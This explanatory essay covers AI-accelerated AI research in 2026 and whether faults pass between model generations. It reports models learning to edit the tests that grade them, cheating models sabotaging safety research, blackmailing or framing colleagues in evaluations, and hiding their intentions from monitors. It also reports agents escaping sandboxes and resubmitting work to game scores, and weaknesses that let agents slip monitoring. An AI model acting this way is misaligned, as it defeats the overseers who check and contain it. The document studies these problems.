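Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on and takes less computation. The effect also mostly disappeared when the student's instructions differed from those it had seen during fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a far smaller model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments,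 shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal.

A company comes closest to these conditions when it builds several models on one pretrained base, as Anthropic may have done with the three unreleased models that METR examined. Pretraining each model from scratch takes months longer, but it probably reduces how much one generation passes on to the next in this way.

### Learned cheating

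Models can learn to cheat without any hidden signal when a score rewards cheating. If developers reward a model for passing tests, the model may learn to change the tests, which is a form of reward hacking.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how such cheating passes from a teacher model to a student model. A model had to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both its answer and the program that checked the answer. They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, though no one had asked o4-mini to cheat.

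Researchers fine-tuned other models on o4-mini's attempts and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned on the attempts first, it ended up cheating about 96% of the time. It also cheated on a separate programming benchmark, where the share of passing answers that used some form of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated at all.

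When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen's cheating stayed near zero and the model solved more of the problems honestly. They could find those examples because a computer can check arithmetic exactly, but it can't check a choice of research direction that way.

Cheating can also lead to other bad behaviour. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that Claude models that had learned to cheat at coding went on to sabotage safety research, among other things. Such a model would be a poor choice for checking its successor for faults.

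Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. It then misbehaved more in evaluations that included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this, although a team at the UK AI Security Institute had found no measurable benefit from that method in its own models.

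They also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this idea, even when they argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. They tested only one model on one set of problems, but the results show that a model can pass a direct check of its beliefs and still behave badly after later training.

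Developers try to remove opportunities to cheat before training starts. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had an agent search its practice environments for weaknesses until the agent could find no more. Such checks can miss a lot. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before training but merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, while others closed leaks, such as a version history that contained the correct answer.

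### How faults build up

A simple model shows how much depends on the checks. Suppose that each new generation adds faults that affect a share e of its research tasks. Checks then remove a share d of all the faults present, old and new, and the rest pass to the next generation. If F is the share of tasks affected after one round of checks, the share after the next round is:

next F = (F + e) × (1 − d)

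The faults settle at the level where each round of checks removes as many as the new generation adds:

F = e × (1 − d) / d

The table shows this level if each generation adds faults to 1% of tasks.

| Share of faults that checks remove (d) | Share of tasks affected in the long run |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% |

With poor checks, the faults also take a long time to reach their final level, and if d is zero they never level off. If d is 10%, they affect only 3.7% of tasks after five generations, so the problem would at first look less serious than it will become.

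Detection may also get worse as models become more capable and harder to understand. Khalifa and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which a model cheated openly at first and then, under more training pressure, learned to hide its intentions while still cheating. Suppose that d is 90% in the first generation and falls by 10 percentage points in each later one.

| Generation | Detection rate (d) | Faults found | Faults remaining |
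|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.85% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| 7 | 30% | 0.62% | 1.44% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.30% | 2.66% |

The checks find fewer faults with each generation, so developers might conclude that their models are getting safer when they are getting less safe. They could guard against this by planting known faults and counting how many the checks catch, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

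Some faults fade and others grow as they pass to the next generation, which the formula doesn't account for. If each new generation multiplies the share of tasks affected by old faults by g, before the checks, faults keep building up unless g × (1 − d) is below 1. A fresh pretraining run might halve the old faults. With d at 10%, the share of tasks affected would then settle at 1.6% instead of 9%. Reinforcement learning can make faults grow, as it did when cheating in 1.2% of the training examples led to cheating in 96% of answers. If a fault doubles every generation, the checks have to remove more than half of it each time to stop it from building up.

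### Better safety research can also carry over

The same loop can help developers, because AI researchers can use a better method to find or correct faults in their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether agents could develop such methods themselves.

The team chose ten faults that existing benchmarks could measure, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. To discourage narrow solutions, the team combined several benchmarks into the score and rejected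 any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The leading methods reduced all ten faults on another benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

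In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit across more than 50 attempts, so the true gap between the two versions may be larger.

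This is good evidence that AI can help remove faults that people already know how to measure. In the simple model, such help would raise d for those faults and leave it unchanged for others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Cheating in Countdown-Code grew during reinforcement learning.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged cases, but the agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so the reviewer might share their blind spots. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a model that tried harder might be much more difficult to catch.

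Chen and colleagues expect progress on safety to slow as faults get harder to observe. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and developers may need many such runs to see one reliably. This is another reason safety research could fall behind capabilities.

### The time that checks take

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training to deal with safety problems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to work in. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), published by OpenAI, says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.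 Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI directed teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

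Some doubts remained after the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses, found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

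These pauses were about models escaping, and none of the companies said that a fault had passed from one model to the next. But the pauses show how much time a safety problem can add to the loop. Eleven days adds about 4% to a nine-month cycle from discovery to successor, but about a quarter to a six-week gap between new models.

Checks take up a larger share of development time as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a company takes nine months to develop each generation of AI researchers, including one month of checks, and AI makes everything except the checks ten times faster. Each generation then takes 1.8 months, more than half of it spent on checks. The company could skip them and produce a new generation every 0.8 months, or 15 a year. But if each generation added faults to another 1% of research tasks and nobody removed them, faults would affect 15% of those tasks by the end of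 the year.

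## What has been measured inside AI companies

The last example assumed that AI makes nearly all the work of developing a model ten times faster. AI companies have reported gains of about that size, but only in how much code their staff produce or how productive they feel. The gains get smaller as the measure gets closer to how quickly the models improve, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

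### Why large gains shrink

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Much of a researcher's job isn't coding, so this doesn't amount to eight times as much research. If a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times the code multiplies that output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The company's research effort rises by less than its labour, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. If effort rises with the cube root of labour, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, 2.8 times the labour gives 1.4 times the effort. The extra effort speeds up only the progress that comes from software. If half of all progress normally comes from software and the other half from computing power, which keeps growing at its old rate, the models improve 1.2 times as fast as before.

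| Level | Gain in the example |
|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 |
| One researcher's output | 2.8 |
| The company's research effort | 1.4 |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.2 |

These assumptions may be too pessimistic, especially about chips. But they show how a huge increase in code could make little difference to progress, and why it helps to measure progress directly.

### What employees report

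Uplift is how many times more a researcher or team achieves with AI help than without it. The easiest way to measure it is to ask people, and the answers from Anthropic's staff have risen quickly. Early on, heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a system card (a report the company publishes with a new model) quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments. Staff later reported an uplift of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

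METR, which reported the October figure, considers it very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of its reasons: people put little effort into answering informal Slack polls, and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

It is also unclear what people mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one natural reading of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. A gain of that size is very unlikely, according to the post. But an employee might well do one task four times faster and report that figure, even though the rest of the day's work went no faster.

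Outside estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post published shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. These figures are one person's judgement, but they cover the same kind of work at about the same time.

METR has criticised such surveys and run its own. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers. In the same month, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Its own survey asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how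 much more value they produced, since the two can differ a lot when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped.

### Counts of code and automated work

Companies can count code without relying on anyone's memory, but its value is harder to measure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. If the eightfold increase in code applied to the same code, people would have written up to 1.6 times as much as before, while also supervising Claude. This isn't a reliable estimate, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same people and dates, but it shows that people don't necessarily write less code when AI writes most of it.

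Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He says this holds in all the economic models he considered, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as code written before 2025.

Amdahl's law helps explain why the increase is informative. Suppose a researcher spends half of her time coding, and agents make that half eight times faster. If every project still needs the same mix of code and other work, she finishes projects 1.8 times as fast and produces only 1.8 times as much code. To produce eight times as much, she must also be getting help with the other work or have moved to projects that use far more code. In the second case, the extra code is probably worth something to her, since she chose to produce it.

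The weak point is the assumption about the code. If agents need twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold, and the square-root rule from the earlier example gives an uplift of 2 instead of 2.8. Some of the code also does low-priority work, like the hundreds of fixes Claude shipped in April. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

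Anthropic's automation figures avoid the problem of counting lines of code. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. The same shares could mean quite different speedups. Suppose they describe how staff used to spend their time, that the work Claude leads now takes a tenth as long, and that the work it collaborates on takes half as long. The work as a whole would then go 2.2 times as fast. If collaboration saved only a fifth of the time, it would go 1.6 times as fast.

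Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these shares, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. That is doubtful, because the tasks automated first were probably the easiest to specify and check.

### Controlled trials

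In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results.

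The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. The error in their self-reports is more relevant to the surveys. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents make the same error, a reported uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, but these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

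In February, METR (2026) described a different problem in later trials. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them. It would save her two hours, or 20%. If she keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is half an hour out of seven, or 7%. METR therefore considered its newer estimate a likely lower bound on the real benefit. It also thought it was missing data on the people who used AI most, and expected the problem to get worse as the tools improved.

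Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how quickly people finish their tasks, not whether the company chose better experiments, had enough chips to run them, or ended up with a better model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and saw far more internal data than outsiders usually do. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data included measures of training, the scores of unreleased models, staff numbers and spending on agents.

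METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

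METR's overall estimate, which also took the interviews and other data into account, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

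Most of this help came from AI systems assisting people, because AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR also looked for anything that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. This is important evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments already holds AI research back. But METR was not confident in its conclusion, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic was also adding chips quickly. A company that has enough chips for its experiments while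 its supply is growing can still run short if the supply stops growing or the number of AI researchers rises much faster.

### What the public can check

METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

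Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who responded to the report, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

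His second reason is plausible, since a list of the changes that had helped most would be useful to any competitor. But withholding the evidence means that readers must rely on METR's judgement for the most important claims. METR says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared.

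Readers can check some of the evidence for the benchmark figure, because many of the scores belong to released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at these models could argue that there was one large jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate. The newest unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Without them, the estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7, according to Infobae.

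### Well-specified tasks

The index measures tasks that software or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond such tasks to "messy" ones that are harder to define. The doubling could therefore be misleading, because developers can train models directly on tasks with clear scores, while research often depends on choosing a question or recognising a weak result.

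Even in programming, test results may overstate how useful a model's work is. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. About half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. If a model's pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the share of usable solutions might rise only from 20% to 40%. Both shares double, but 60% of the solutions would still be unusable. The usable share could also grow by less than the pass rate if later models got better mainly at passing tests.

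The index measures general ability, so it could also miss progress in the skills that feed back into AI research. Anthropic's Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, which Mowshowitz considers about a month of progress, but it did much better than Mythos 5 on the test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and spent less effort on its general skills.

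### The choice of baseline

Whether progress has doubled also depends on the period used for comparison. METR says Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast. But if an ordinary rate for a company like Anthropic was 13 points a year, the later rate is only about 1.5 times normal.

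AI progress also sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any company grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's main baseline starts at about that time, so METR is mostly comparing Anthropic's recent progress with a period when the field was already moving fast. Slow progress across the field is therefore less likely to explain the doubling, though Anthropic itself could still have been slow during the baseline period.

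The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. AI systems did little of the research at the time, so a new training method can apparently almost double the rate of progress without much help from them. METR's conclusion therefore depends on more than the timing of the change. The evidence that might distinguish the effect of a new method from that of AI assistance is probably among the material that Anthropic considered most sensitive.

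If the assumptions in the first example are right, the acceleration is surprisingly large. For models to improve 1.9 times as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast. By the cube-root rule, that would take 22 times as much labour, which is more than even the Slack polls suggest. One of the assumptions is therefore probably wrong, unless the index overstates the gain. A shortage of chips may hold research back less than the rule implies, or software may provide more than half of Anthropic's progress. Experimental compute may also have grown faster than before, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute.

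### Lower estimates from the same year

Anthropic's public statements in 2026 were more cautious. Its August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The private version's central estimate was a speedup factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

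METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

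These figures are closer than they look. The August report covers models up to mid-July, while METR's estimate includes two models that finished training later. METR's 1.9 also counts progress from every cause. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplied the speed by about 1.7. Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled the speed of its progress and METR's finding that the speed had almost doubled could therefore both be correct. But the uncertainty is wide enough that the effect of AI alone could have been above 2.

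Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems to suggest the opposite. On research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, the company's agents did no better in July 2026 than their average for the year so far.

But this result concerns agents working without help, while METR found that AI speeds up work at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. Staff may also give a better agent harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. The data also come from a different company and end in July, before Anthropic finished two of the unreleased models in METR's assessment.

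| Evidence | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | Effect of AI on research speed, models up to mid-July 2026 | Below 2 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's estimate in September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress from all causes, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR | Progress from all causes, including unreleased models, to October 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
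| OpenAI's research tasks | Success of agents working alone, January to July 2026 | No clear improvement |

Records of discoveries made outside the companies offer another way to look for an acceleration. In an August 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. A discovery is closer to the goal of research than a benchmark score, and anyone can check a public record. But a company that finds a better training method may keep it secret, and outside researchers may not have the models its staff use. Public discoveries could therefore continue at their old pace for some time after research inside a company had sped up. They could also speed up without any change in AI research, for instance if mathematicians began to use existing models.

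### Why doubled speed is not yet self-sustaining

METR found that Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. METR's measurement therefore can't show directly whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff.

A doubling could instead be a single jump. Suppose that better agents suddenly double the speed of software progress, from a threefold gain in efficiency per year to ninefold, and that the company then stops adding people and chips. With a total elasticity of 0.8, as in the earlier example of a weak loop, each further doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate by 13%. After five doublings, which would take about two years, the growth rate is back where it was before the jump. For much of that time, progress would look fast even though the loop was too weak to sustain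 it.

METR's figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate since, which can show that progress has sped up but not whether it is still speeding up. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it sees a significant risk that more capable models will cause even faster acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 9% gain in research productivity per index point, against the 15% they thought necessary. Their estimate was an average up to mid-2026, so the gain may well be higher now.

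Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI able to do the research without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Crossing that threshold would be a good reason for stronger precautions, because faster progress leaves less time for checks. But the threshold is about the speed of progress, and a company can cross it while the growing difficulty of research still outweighs the feedback from better AI researchers.
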